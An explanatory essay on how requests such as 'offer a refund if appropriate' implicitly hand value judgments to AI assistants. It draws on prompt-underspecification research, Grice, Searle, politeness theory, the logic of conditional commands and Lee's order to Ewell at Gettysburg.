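# Implicit Delegation of Decisions in Requests to AI Assistants

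## What is an implicit delegation, and which requests contain one?

People often give AI assistants requests that leave a value judgment open. For example, "Reply to these forty complaints and offer a refund if appropriate" requires the assistant to decide which customers should get their money back, but gives no criteria for deciding. The user has delegated an evaluative judgment, which is a decision about what is good, fitting, important or enough that the facts alone do not settle. The delegation is implicit because the user does not mention it. Managers delegated decisions to employees in the same way long before AI assistants existed.

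Suppose that twenty-eight of the forty complaints are clear. Eighteen customers received broken goods and complained the same day, and ten want a refund that they have already had. Almost anyone would refund the eighteen and refuse the ten. The other twelve are borderline. In four of them, the shop sent the wrong colour, but the customer used the product for weeks before complaining. In six, the shop did everything right, but the courier came too late for a birthday or wedding. In two, the customer misread the size chart.

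A standard is what someone uses to decide whether a word such as "appropriate" applies to a case. One reasonable standard is to refund people when the shop made a mistake, which gives four refunds among the twelve. Another is to refund people who lost out through no fault of their own, which gives ten. Over the whole batch, the shop pays twenty-two refunds under the first standard and twenty-eight under the second. The assistant could not work out which standard to use from any delivery record, and the owner finds forty courteous replies in the outbox under either one.

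### Who hands the judgment to whom

A user may type a sentence like this one, or a business that configures an assistant may write it into the assistant's standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation and customers normally never see. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on its models, and the end users in its January 2026 announcement of a new constitution for Claude. If an employee of the shop types the refund sentence, the employee is the user. If the shop has put "offer refunds where appropriate" into a support chatbot's standing instructions, the user is the complaining customer, who does not know that the sentence exists and whose refund depends on how the model interprets it.

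Businesses leave many gaps of this kind. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who builds a travel adviser on a language model. The developer specifies the task and the tone and tells the model not to handle transactions, but doesn't say whether it should warn travellers about the weather or remind them about visas. The developer may not care, but Yang and colleagues think it at least as likely that the developer never noticed, because people usually write such instructions by trying a few examples and fixing whatever looks wrong.

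The companies that train the models are also indirectly involved in the delegation. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that a model's preferences about what makes an action reasonable or a response appropriate come from training and corporate design decisions, and that users who take the output for neutral information may adopt those preferences without knowing it. Developers say openly that they expect models to fill gaps. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains OpenAI's published rules for its models, extends the company's framework for ranking instructions to underspecified ones. When instructions are underspecified, OpenAI expects a model that acts through tools to fill in details on its own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

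### Three conditions

A request contains an implicit delegation when all of the following hold:

1. The task needs an evaluative judgment.
2. The request, together with whatever else the model has to go on, does not settle that judgment.
3. Nobody marks it. The requester does not mention handing over a judgment, and the assistant does not mention making one.

"Sort these complaints by date" fails the first condition, since the dates determine the order. Most tasks depend partly on fact and partly on preference. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists "subjectivity" among the properties of a task delegated to an AI system, and defines it as the extent to which success is a matter of preference rather than fact. Its example of a highly subjective task is designing a compelling logo, which it says would probably need a human to specify the values and give several rounds of feedback. People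 who order a logo usually expect this. Refund decisions are harder to classify, because answering a complaint is mostly looking things up, and the evaluative part comes at the end and takes a second.

The second condition depends on more than the wording. "Refund any order that arrived more than five days late" settles the matter in the request itself. But a shop can also settle it with a refund policy in the standing instructions, and then "offer a refund if appropriate" is an ordinary instruction to follow that policy. The same phrase can be an implicit delegation at a shop that has no such policy, so searching for phrases can miscount implicit delegations.

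Either the user or the assistant can mark a delegation. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, programs that search the web at length and write up what they find, on queries with important information left out. The agents got no warning that anything might be missing. An agent could ask the user, state an assumption and go on, or answer as though the query were complete. Every agent did the last of these most often. If an assistant writes "I treated late deliveries as refundable" above its forty replies, the owner knows that there was a decision and can reverse it, so the delegation is no longer implicit. If it had sent only the replies, all three conditions would hold.

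Marking matters because many people believe they are keeping the judgment for themselves. When *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how they wanted AI to take part in everyday tasks, many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the consequential decisions or the final approval. One participant wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". This wish is sensible, but it contains an implicit delegation, because the AI decides which changes are major and the participant sees only those.

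### Applying, guessing and choosing a standard

A model may do any of three different things when it acts on the word "appropriate" in a request, and people tend to object to only one of them.

The model may have applied a known standard. Suppose the shop's policy is to refund customers when the shop made a mistake. The model still has to decide whether a product photo that made a grey jacket look blue was a mistake. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that the general principles developers write to shape model behaviour do not determine how they apply in particular cases. That seems true of refund policies too. Even the most explicit rule leaves some judgment to the model, though the shop has already decided what matters.

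Or the model may have guessed the user's standard. The owner has firm views about late couriers but has never written them down, so the model works from past refunds, the tone of the website and what small shops usually do. Yang and colleagues measured how well models guess in a related setting. They took sixty requirements, across three tasks, that human annotators had judged important, and tested whether models met them when the prompt left them out. In 41.1% of cases, the models met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, where the figure was 70.7%, and much worse on requirements that apply only to some inputs, such as a weather warning, where it was 22.9%. Performance also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when requirements were left out as when they were written down. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and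 the stronger ones guessed better, so newer models probably do better still. The gap between format and special cases matters more here, because a refund for a late wedding present is a special case.

The owner may also never have thought about late couriers. Then they have no standard for the model to guess, so the model has to choose one.

Only choosing transfers the whole judgment to the model, because the owner then has no standard for the refund at the time of the decision. When the model applies the shop's policy, anyone can check the refund against that policy. When it guesses what the owner would want, the owner can object that they would never have paid the refund, and the model has then made a mistake by the owner's standard. When it chooses, the owner may dislike the outcome and may form a view on couriers in response, but until then the only standard is the model's.

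*The Model of Rules* (Dworkin, 1967) draws a version of this distinction in legal philosophy. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol must use judgment, since experience is hard to rank, but he has discretion only in a weak sense because his superiors have set the standard. A sergeant who may pick any five has discretion in a strong sense, because his superiors have set no standard for the choice. Dworkin added that a sergeant with strong discretion can still be criticised for choosing stupidly or out of spite. Likewise, a model that chooses a refund standard can be criticised for a rule that favours rude customers over polite ones, even if the owner had no view.

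Guessing and choosing are hard to tell apart from outside, since both may end in ten refunds. The difference is also one of degree, because a guess from thin evidence relies mostly on the model's own default and only a little on what it knows about the user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that underspecified requests leave assistants reliant on their priors, the expectations they bring from training. It also cites an experiment in which many models were strongly susceptible to nudges in how products were displayed when prices and ratings matched. Giving the models an explicit profile of the user suppressed the effect. So when the user's standard is missing, incidental details of page layout sometimes determine the choice instead of the model's considered default.

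A rough test is to ask the owner, before the replies go out, what they would do about a late courier. If they answer at once, the model was guessing a preference they already had, but if they have to stop and think, it was making the choice for them. Many owners will be in between, with a leaning they could not have put into words until someone asked.

### Ambiguity, missing facts and "you decide"

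Three neighbouring things are easy to confuse with implicit delegation, partly because researchers use the same few words for all of them.

If the shop has two folders with forty complaints in each, "these forty complaints" is ambiguous because it could refer to either set, and naming the folder resolves this. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity in this strict sense, where an expression has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Tall" is vague because no particular height makes a person tall. Many evaluative words are both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and after someone has settled on emotional harm, it remains unclear which cases count. "Appropriate" might mean fair to the customer or good for the business, and each meaning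 has borderline cases.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then use "ambiguity" for both, so their main concept, ambiguity collapse, is close to implicit delegation. Ambiguity collapse happens when a model is given a term with several legitimate interpretations and returns a single one, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally settle its meaning. One harm they describe is "normative smuggling". For example, a hiring manager asks which applicant is the most qualified, the model ranks the applicants by whatever signs it treats as relevant, and the manager takes the result for an objective assessment. This case meets all three conditions for an implicit delegation. But ambiguity collapse requires a contestable term, and people can delegate a judgment without using one, for instance by asking for a bill with the tip included.

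A missing fact is something else again. If complaint number seventeen gives no delivery date, someone can look the date up, and the gap closes. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) and *LHAW* (2026), which both test whether models can cope with incomplete requests, reserve the word "underspecification" for cases of this sort, in which the request is clear and necessary information is absent. It is more useful here to take the word broadly and call a request underspecified whenever it leaves open something that someone must settle in order to carry it out. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, take the broad view and divide underspecified questions into four types:

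- A necessary component may be missing, as in "what's the capital?", which names no country.
- A reference may be open. "The Giants" could be a football team or a baseball team.
- The perspective may be open, as when someone asks when the First World War broke out and could mean it politically or militarily.
- The standard or preference may be open. Their example is a request for the best smartwatches available in 2023.

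Of the four types, only an open standard calls for an evaluative judgment. Huang and colleagues observe that an open standard allows many readings, possibly infinitely many, whereas "the Giants" could mean only two teams. They also found that between 16% and 53% of the questions in four widely used test sets were underspecified. Those figures combine all four types, so we can't tell from them how common open standards are, and test questions with fixed answers are a poor place to look for them anyway.

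A request is missing a standard, rather than a fact, when more information about the situation would not close the gap. Even if the model had every delivery record the shop has, it would be no closer to knowing what counts as "appropriate". But if the owner already has a view on late couriers, that view is also a fact the model lacks. Guessing the owner's standard is therefore partly a missing-fact problem, which the model can solve by asking. If the owner has no view yet, the model has to choose a standard, and asking can't solve that because the owner has no answer to give.

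Whether anyone notices a gap in a request also depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents, which are AI assistants that act through tools, on tasks whose goal, context or constraints the researchers had removed or blurred. Unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, in part because agents stopped to request what they needed. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. The constraints were definite rules that the researchers held back, so the parallel with value judgments is loose. Still, a refund standard acts as a constraint in the forty-complaints task, and the assistant will finish the work even if the user leaves it out.

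In open delegation, someone explicitly hands over a decision, as in "You decide who gets a refund." This meets the first two conditions but not the third. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, describes users who asked "what should I say" dozens of times in one conversation or wrote "tell me what to do". Such users may be handing over more than is good for them, and a few later regretted messages that the assistant had drafted. But they knew they were asking for a decision, whereas the shop owner thinks the request was for forty emails.

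*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) calls a delegation "open" whenever the client leaves the task incompletely specified, whether or not the client says so. It counts conditional instructions with an unspecified condition as a special case. By this usage, every implicit delegation is open. An implicit delegation differs from other open delegations because no explicit agreement covers the decision left open. The paper calls a delegation "strict" when it rests on an explicit agreement. The contractor knows that the client is relying on it and accepts the task, and each side knows this of the other. In the refund example, the agreement covers writing the replies but not how much compensation a late courier warrants, which neither side has raised.

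### The wordings that do it

Implicit delegations come in several grammatical forms, and some are much easier to spot than others.

| Form | Example | What the requester leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional phrase | "Send a reminder if needed" | When a reminder is worth the annoyance |
| Evaluative adjective | "Book a hotel at a reasonable price" | How much is too much |
| Verb with a built-in standard | "Clean up this folder"; "Prioritise my emails" | What counts as clutter; whose messages matter most |
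| Selection without criteria | "Give me the three main points" | What makes a point a main one |
| Omitted quantity | "Add a tip" | How generous to be |

A careful reader can notice the judgment in a conditional phrase such as "if needed", which leaves open who decides, or in an evaluative adjective such as "reasonable", which plainly expresses an opinion. Verbs such as "clean up", requests for the three main points, and instructions to add a tip contain no such hedge. They are grammatically plain commands, like "print this page", and nothing in their wording shows the writer or the reader that the model will have to make a value judgment. Several of the tasks given to people and models in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) take this form, including ranking the emails in an inbox, picking five important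 points for introducing someone, and working out a restaurant bill with tip. Another task, to "standardize" a list of dates in which some put the month first and some the day, sounds clerical but requires choosing one country's convention over another's.

The table shows where to look for implicit delegations, but it can't determine whether a request contains one. "Restart the server if needed" delegates no value judgment when the monitoring screen shows "restart required". Deleting "if appropriate" from the refund request still leaves the assistant to decide how warmly to apologise and whether the angriest customer deserves the longest reply.

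One objection is that this definition covers nearly every request, and to a large extent it does. Falcone and Castelfranchi held that delegating an action to an autonomous agent always requires some openness, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues grant that models often have to settle on one interpretation to be useful. An assistant that treated every adjective as a grant of moral authority would be very hard to use. But requests differ in how much the assistant's judgment affects the outcome. The refund example suggests a way to measure this, which is to take two standards that reasonable people hold and count the cases in which they disagree. Both standards lead to the same reply for thirty-four of the forty complaints. The other six come from customers whose couriers were late, and whether they get their money back depends entirely on which standard the model happened to use.

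## How does "if appropriate" pass a judgment to the reader?

Someone who receives the message "Reply to Dana and copy in her manager if appropriate" understands at once that they have to decide whether to copy in the manager, even though the phrase "if appropriate" doesn't mention a decision or who should make it. Readers reach most of that understanding by working out what the sender must have meant. Philosophers and linguists have studied this kind of reasoning since the 1960s, almost entirely between people. Suppose, for example, that the sender runs a small theatre, that Dana works for its lighting supplier, and that Dana has missed a delivery date.

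### Working out what the sender meant

The philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), started from the observation that people regularly convey more than they say. He called the extra content an implicature. Hearers can recover it because they assume that the speaker is following the "cooperative principle", which is roughly to say what the conversation needs at that point. Grice divided the principle into four groups of maxims:

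- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the remark would be irrelevant if they knew it was shut, so the driver concludes that the passer-by thinks it may well be open. The passer-by can cancel this implicature without contradicting themselves by adding "but it closes at six".

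The message about Dana yields to the same treatment:

1. The sender mentioned copying in the manager. By the maxim of relation, the sender must regard this as a live option.
2. The sender could have written "copy in her manager", which is shorter and stronger. By the maxim of quantity, the sender had a reason to hold back, and the likeliest reason is that they are not sure the manager should see the reply.
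3. The sender made the copying depend on whether it is appropriate, without explaining what would make it so or offering to settle the matter later.
4. A cooperative sender does not give instructions that the reader can't carry out. So the sender must think that the reader can tell.
5. The sender knows that the reader can reason this way and has done nothing to prevent it.
6. The sender therefore means the reader to decide.

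The reasoning in step 2 is standard in work on the word "if". *Classifying conditionals* (Elder, 2015) explains Grice's view that a speaker who uses "if" signals that they don't know the condition to be true, and the hearer infers that the speaker could not use a stronger word such as "since". With "since", the request would be "Copy in her manager, since it's appropriate", which leaves the reader nothing to decide.

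Step 4 is the weakest because it assumes the sender thought about what the reader can tell. The sender may have typed the phrase from habit. The reader's inference is still reasonable, since it concerns what a cooperative person would mean by those words, but if the sender did write from habit, the reader accepts a delegation that nobody consciously made.

The delegation is an implicature, so the sender can cancel it in advance by writing "if appropriate, but check with me first", or deny it afterwards. If Dana's manager is furious, the sender can protest that they never told anyone to decide such a thing. That would be literally true, as it would not be if they had written "you decide".

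### Requests in the form of questions

The message about Dana has the grammar of a command, but many requests do not. In *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975), the philosopher John Searle tried to explain how "Can you pass the salt?" works as a request although it is phrased as a question. He pointed out that for any request, the hearer must be able to do the act, the speaker must want it done, and the act must lie in the future. Speakers can make a request indirectly by asking about one of these conditions or by stating that it holds. "Can you pass the salt?" asks about ability, and "I'd like you to pass the salt" states a wish. A speaker can also mention the reasons for an act, as in "It would be a good idea to leave now."

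The hearer infers the request from the question "Can you pass the salt?" in much the way Grice described. At dinner, the speaker can already see that the hearer is able to pass the salt, so a cooperative speaker must have another purpose in asking. Being able to pass the salt is a condition for passing it, and people at dinner often want salt, so the hearer concludes that the speaker is asking for it.

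Clauses with "if" draw on the same list. "If you can" concerns the hearer's ability, "if you don't mind" their willingness, and "if appropriate" the reasons for the act. A person who says "Pass the salt, if you can reach it" may or may not doubt that the hearer can reach it, so an "if" is poor evidence that the speaker is uncertain.

The psychologist Herbert Clark tested how people deal with this in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979). In five experiments, callers phoned 950 local merchants with ordinary requests for information. Clark distinguished between literal questions that the caller means seriously and those asked only as a formality. Someone who takes "Do you know the time?" seriously answers the literal question and gives the time, as in "Yes, I do, it's six", while someone who takes it as a formality just says "It's six". Clark identified six kinds of information that hearers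 use to tell the difference, including how conventional the wording is and what they think the speaker is trying to do.

Callers' apparent plans affected how liquor merchants answered when asked whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than five dollars. Merchants were more likely to volunteer the price when callers first said they wanted to buy some bourbon than when they first said they had five dollars to spend. Callers with five dollars needed only a yes or no to know whether they could buy the bottle.

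Clark's distinction also applies to "if appropriate", where the condition may be serious or a formality. His merchants had an easier job because they knew the price of the bourbon and only had to infer how much the caller wanted to be told. The person answering Dana has to infer whether the condition raises a question at all, and if it does, they can't look up the answer.

### Why people soften requests

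Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson offered the best-known explanation of why people go to this trouble, in *Politeness* (1987). They argued that everyone has two social wants, which they called "face". One is the want to have others' approval. The other is the want to act without interference, and any request threatens it. Speakers choose how much to soften a request according to how serious the threat is, which Brown and Levinson expressed as a sum:

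*W = D + P + R*

*W* is the weight of the threat, *D* the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* how large an imposition the request is in their culture. When *W* is small, people say "Shut the door". As it grows, they give reasons, apologise, ask instead of telling, or only hint and leave the hearer to infer the request. Brown and Levinson counted clauses such as "if you can" as hedges on a request, because they give the hearer a way to refuse without open conflict.

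This politeness makes firm requests and open ones look alike. Speakers use the same words to offer a way out for show as to offer one the hearer may really take. Colleagues who know each other can usually tell which is meant, but a stranger often can't.

By Brown and Levinson's formula, people have little reason to soften requests to an AI assistant, because the assistant has no power over them and a request to copy in one more person is hardly an imposition. If users followed the formula, "if appropriate" would express real doubt more often when addressed to an assistant than when addressed to a colleague. But people who write many work emails a day probably use the same phrasing with an assistant, and some of the instructions that assistants receive were originally written for staff.

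### Three theories of a command with an "if"

Linguists disagree about what an "if" does to a command. *Imperative conditionals* (Parsons, 2015) sets out several answers using the example "Attack at dawn if the weather is fine!" Each answer has consequences for who judges the weather, although none is about that question. These consequences become important when the condition is a value judgment.

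The officer might be ordering the soldiers to make the conditional "if the weather is fine, you attack at dawn" true. On the simplest account of "if", they disobey only if the weather is fine and they don't attack. They comply if they attack in fine weather, and in bad weather they comply whether they attack or not.

Parsons objects that this ignores a difference in direction. The order permits the same three outcomes as "Let the weather not be fine if you do not attack!", which is absurd. To argue that the absurdity doesn't come only from soldiers' inability to control the weather, he compares two commands about things people can partly control, "Run if you see the tiger!" and "See the tiger only if you run!" Both permit the same outcomes, but the first tells you to fit your running to what you see, and the second tells you to fit what you see to your running. He admits he is somewhat unsure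 how decisive this is.

On this theory, nobody's opinion about the condition matters. Soldiers who honestly thought the morning was too cloudy have still disobeyed if it was fine. If the same holds for "if appropriate", there has to be a fact about what is appropriate, which the reader can get right or wrong. The objection about direction also matters in practice here, because the person answering Dana can influence whether copying in the manager is appropriate. They could write a reply so mild that a manager wouldn't need to see it. Under the theory, that counts as obeying the instruction, but the theatre owner might well call it dodging.

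A conditional command may take effect only if its condition holds. Parsons borrows the philosopher Michael Dummett's comparison of such a command to a sealed envelope containing the words "Attack at dawn", with a note on the outside to open it if the weather is fine. If the weather is bad, the soldiers have received no command. This fits a case Parsons describes, in which a soldier sees that rain is certain, takes a sleeping pill and sleeps through a wet dawn. The soldier would not have attacked even in fine weather, but most people would say that the soldier did not disobey.

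Parsons finds the envelope too simple for longer orders, such as one to attack unless the weather is fine and "otherwise flee, but only if it is Thursday". He suggests replacing it with a function, a rule that takes the circumstances as input and outputs what the soldiers must do.

If the note on the envelope sets a condition about the weather, the officer can check afterwards whether the soldiers should have opened it. But if the note reads "open if appropriate", the person holding the envelope decides whether they are under any command. The officer can disagree later, but only by relying on a view of what was appropriate that was not written on the envelope. The reader has to fill in part of the function's rule before the function can give any output.

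**A statement about what the reader should do.** *Iffy Endorsements* (Kaufmann and Kaufmann, 2021) defends the view that a command contains an unspoken word much like "should". "Take an apple" means roughly that you should take an apple, with added restrictions that explain why nobody replies "That's false". "If you are hungry, take an apple" means that if you are hungry, you should take one. This explains why people can infer "You should open the window" from "If it's hot inside, open the window" and "It's hot inside".

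Any "should" depends on somebody's goals or rules. Kaufmann and Kaufmann argue that these goals or rules need not be the speaker's. For example, a stranger who tells you to take the bus to New York may not care how you travel. Cleo Condoravdi and Sven Lauer instead include the speaker's preferences in the meaning of a command, and explain the stranger's advice by supposing that the stranger has temporarily adopted your goals. So researchers disagree about whose goals or rules a command depends on, even when it doesn't include "if appropriate".

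The "should" analysis can make instructions with evaluative conditions trivially true. If "appropriate" means something close to "what you should do", then "copy in her manager if appropriate" means "if you should copy in her manager, you should copy in her manager". The reader can't learn from this when to act. The instruction is informative only if "appropriate" refers to some further standard that the reader can find elsewhere.

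A request with "if appropriate" still conveys that the sender is content for the action to happen. Kaufmann and Kaufmann point out that "Study logic. But I absolutely don't want you to" sounds wrong. Adding an "if" does not remove the effect. "If you want to do semantics, you have to study logic. So don't even think about it" sounds natural, but it becomes strange if the plain command "study logic" replaces "you have to study logic". Someone who writes "copy in her manager if appropriate" has therefore endorsed copying her in whenever it is appropriate, which tilts the reader slightly towards doing it.

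Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, argues that the force of a command comes from context, not grammar. If someone asks what the landlady is demanding and a flatmate answers "Pay your rent by Monday", the flatmate is reporting a demand, not making one. Roberts holds that hearers interpret a direction using the goals and priorities that the people in the conversation openly share. This is probably the most useful of these accounts for the person answering Dana, since they can use those shared goals to judge what is appropriate. If everyone knows that the theatre wants its lights by Friday and doesn't care whom it offends, the goals largely settle the question. But if nobody has ever discussed whether the theatre cares more about its relationship with Dana than about a late delivery, the shared goals aren't enough to settle it.

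### What an "if" tells people about mistakes

Two experiments show that people are careful about how they word and read such instructions. Hilton, Bonnefon and Kemmelmeier (2001), in *Pragmatics at Work*, compared a person following a conditional instruction to a sonar operator looking for enemy submarines. The operator can "miss" a real submarine by failing to act on it, or raise a "false alarm" by attacking something else. Which mistake is worse depends on the situation.

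In the first experiment, 46 students at Heidelberg read about a submarine hunt, an airport search, a speed check at a border and an office that stamps letters. Each scenario had one version in which misses had bad consequences and one in which false alarms did. In one airport version, terrorists were likely to smuggle weapons through, and in the other, most passengers were senior executives who would resent a search. The students rated on a seven-point scale how natural four wordings of the instruction sounded. P stands for the condition and Q for the action.

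| Wording | Misses are costly | False alarms are costly |
|---|---|---|
| If P then Q | 5.74 | 3.10 |
| If and only if P then Q | 4.03 | 4.47 |
| Q only if P | 3.19 | 4.33 |
| If not P then not Q | 2.42 | 4.91 |

Plain "if P then Q" was clearly the best of the four wordings when misses had serious consequences, and clearly the worst when false alarms did. In the false-alarm case, the other three did about equally well.

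The second experiment tested how people read the same wordings. The researchers asked 39 students at a French business school to imagine working under instructions such as "If a customer is touching some clothes, offer him your help". The students said whether they had to offer help, must not offer it, or were free to decide, first when the customer was touching clothes and then when he was not. For "if P then Q", 82% answered that they had to act when the condition held and were free when it did not, both in this scenario and in a second one about choosing suppliers for a restaurant. Only 8% of students in the shop scenario and 13% in the restaurant scenario took the instruction to forbid the action when the condition failed. For "if and only if", 85% and 82% respectively answered that they had to act when the condition held and must not act when it did not. People were divided over "only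 if". In the shop scenario, 56% answered that they were free to decide when the customer was touching clothes and must not offer help when he was not, while 31% read it the same way as "if and only if".

This is much better than people usually do on logic puzzles with "if". Hilton and colleagues suggest that people pay close attention to instructions because they like to know where they are free to do as they please.

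The wording of a request may therefore be a clue to which mistake the sender fears. "Copy in her manager if appropriate" suggests a sender who would be sorrier to leave the manager out, and "only if appropriate" a sender who would be sorrier to involve her needlessly. A standard piece of decision theory shows how a reader could use this. Let *p* be the probability that the sender would want the manager copied in, *M* the cost of wrongly leaving her out and *F* the cost of wrongly including her. Copying her in has the lower expected cost when

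*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*).

If wrongly leaving her out would be three times as bad as wrongly including her, the reader should copy her in whenever *p*, the chance that the sender wants her included, is above one in four. This calculation works only if the sender has a view on the matter. If the sender has never thought about it, the reader's guess can't be right or wrong, so *p* has no meaning.

Hilton and colleagues tested only conditions that anyone could observe, and told participants to follow the instructions strictly. In their study, 82% of students reported that they were free once they had established that the customer was not touching any clothes. A value judgment in the condition seems to move that freedom earlier, to deciding whether the condition holds. Nobody reads "copy in her manager if appropriate" as leaving them free to copy the manager in when it is inappropriate, because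 the word "appropriate" rules that out.

### Three readings of "if appropriate"

A sender who adds "if appropriate" to a request could mean at least three things by it.

"If appropriate" could be a real condition, meaning that the sender has not decided whether the manager should see the reply and wants the reader to decide.

"If appropriate" could be a polite softener on a firm request. The sender might want the manager copied in and add "if appropriate" the way other people add "if you wouldn't mind".

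"If appropriate" could also be a hint that the sender expects the answer to be yes, though the reader still has to decide.

Elder gives some reason to take the softener seriously. In the British part of a large collection of recorded English, speakers say "if you like" 44 times. In 36 of those cases the phrase sets no condition and instead hedges a choice of words or a whole statement, as in "I went in with a bone of complaint, if you like". Linguists dispute whether such phrases are still conditionals. Elder thinks they are, but of an indirect kind, like J. L. Austin's sentence "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them". The biscuits are there either way, and the "if" concerns whether the remark is worth making. A softening "if appropriate" would work similarly. The sender wants the manager copied in regardless, and the "if" concerns whether it is all right to ask.

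One way to tell the readings apart is to ask how the sender would react if the reader left the manager out. A sender who meant a real condition would have no complaint, provided the reader had thought about it. A sender who was being polite would say, "But I asked you to copy her in." A sender who was hinting would want to know why, but would accept a good reason.

Readers normally choose between these readings from context. If the message begins "Dana has now missed three deadlines", the sender is probably hinting. If a new employee is writing to the theatre's most senior producer, politeness is a fair guess. If the request covers many cases, such as answering forty complaints with refunds "if appropriate", a real condition is by far the most plausible reading. The sender can't have already decided every case and usually hasn't looked at them, so the phrase is needed to separate the complaints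 that merit refunds from those that don't, which it couldn't do if it were only a courtesy.

Readers can misread "if appropriate" in two ways, with different consequences. Someone who mistakes a softener for a real condition may refuse what was in effect an order. Someone who makes the opposite mistake will do the thing every time, so the sender's condition will have no effect.

### Who judges, and by what standard

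A reader who correctly takes "if appropriate" as a real condition still needs to know who should judge whether it is met, and by what standard. The phrase specifies neither, but other wordings can specify one or both. "If you think it's appropriate" makes the reader the judge but gives no standard. "If the contract requires us to notify her" gives a standard but leaves open who applies it, and two people who read the contract could still disagree. "If our lawyer says the contract requires it" specifies both.

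By default, the reader decides what is appropriate, because they are the only person there when the email has to go out. The sender could have reserved that decision but didn't, so by the reasoning Grice described, it falls to whoever has to act.

Finding a standard is harder, because things are appropriate for some purpose and from somebody's point of view, and the phrase leaves both out. Copying in the manager may suit the theatre if it wants its lights quickly, but Dana may find it humiliating. The manager may feel entitled to know about every missed deadline, or may be tired of emails from theatres. The word also leaves out how strong the reasons must be, so even a reader who cares only about the theatre's interests has to decide whether a slight advantage is enough. The reader has to supply all of this unless they already know the sender's view.

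### Lee's order to Ewell

Historians have argued for more than 150 years about one such instruction. On 1 July 1863, the first day of the Battle of Gettysburg, Confederate troops drove part of the Union army through the town and up onto Cemetery Hill. Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander, wanted the hill and sent word to Richard Ewell, who had recently taken over one of Lee's three corps after Stonewall Jackson's death. Ewell did not attack. The Union army fortified the hill, held it for the next two days and won the battle.

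People usually quote the order as "take the hill if practicable". In Lee's report of January 1864, printed in *Records Related to Franklin County Regiments*, Ewell's instructions were to carry the hill "if he found it practicable, but to avoid a general engagement" until the rest of the army arrived. But in the *Official Report of Lieut. General Richard Ewell* (1863), the message was to attack "if I could do so to advantage". Kristopher White and Chris Mackowski note in HistoryNet's *Second-Guessing Dick Ewell* (2010) that no written order seems to exist, and that "if practicable" first appeared in print in Lee's report, six months after the battle. James Power Smith and Walter Taylor both carried Lee's messages that afternoon. Smith's recollection agreed with Ewell's wording, while Taylor recalled that Lee wanted the hill "if possible".

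These conditions differ. It may be possible to take a hill by losing half a corps, but few generals would consider that an advantage. "Practicable" falls somewhere between the two. Lee's version at least makes Ewell the judge of whether taking the hill was practicable. None of the versions specifies how many casualties the hill was worth or how good the odds had to be.

The warning about a general engagement, meaning a battle between the main bodies of the two armies, added to the difficulty. Bednarski (2014) argues in *Revisiting Lieutenant General Richard S. Ewell's Decision not to Attack Cemetery Hill* that Ewell could not have attacked the hill without starting one, and that the prohibition therefore overrode the permission. But the warning also needed interpreting. Isaac Trimble, a general with Ewell that day, recalled telling him that it hardly applied any more because they had already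 fought a hard battle.

Ewell did go back to Lee, but he asked for support from the neighbouring corps, not for an explanation. According to Smith, whom Bednarski quotes, Lee replied that he had no troops to send but still wished Ewell to take the hill "if it were possible". Ewell now had a second condition as open as the first. In his report, he explained that he could not bring artillery to bear on the hill, that his men had been marching and fighting for twelve hours, and that a fresh division was close by. He decided to wait for that division and take a different hill, but it was not in place until late at night.

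Bednarski surveys views on whether Ewell failed to carry out an order or Lee had left the decision to him, and these closely match the three readings of "if appropriate". Taylor, who had left Ewell that afternoon expecting an attack, later wrote that Ewell had used the discretion that Lee customarily gave his lieutenants. White and Mackowski also think that the order was discretionary and that Ewell judged soundly. These accounts treat "if practicable" as a real condition. The artillery officer Edward Porter Alexander wrote that Ewell seemed to have deliberately let Lee believe "that his orders were being obeyed", which treats the phrase as little more than a courtesy. The historian Douglas Southall Freeman accepted that Ewell had discretion but thought he was unable to use it, and faulted him for lacking the boldness expected of a good soldier. On that view, Lee had hinted at the answer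 he wanted, and Ewell should have needed a strong reason to decline.

Some evidence suggests that Lee expected Ewell to attack. According to a relative, Lee said after the war that Ewell would never take the responsibility of exceeding his orders. The historian Gary Gallagher, whom Bednarski cites, believes that Lee had taught his officers to be daring and take chances. Henry Kyd Douglas, a staff officer, thought Lee had assumed Ewell would act as promptly as Jackson used to. If so, Lee was relying on an understanding he had built up with Jackson, who was now dead. White and Mackowski doubt that even Jackson would have attacked, since he was careful to examine the ground first.

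The recollections may be unreliable because many of Ewell's critics wrote long after the war, when Lee and Ewell were dead and former Confederates were anxious to protect Lee's reputation. Jubal Early, one of Ewell's division commanders, claimed he had favoured an attack, but he also wrote that later developments had convinced him Ewell was right.

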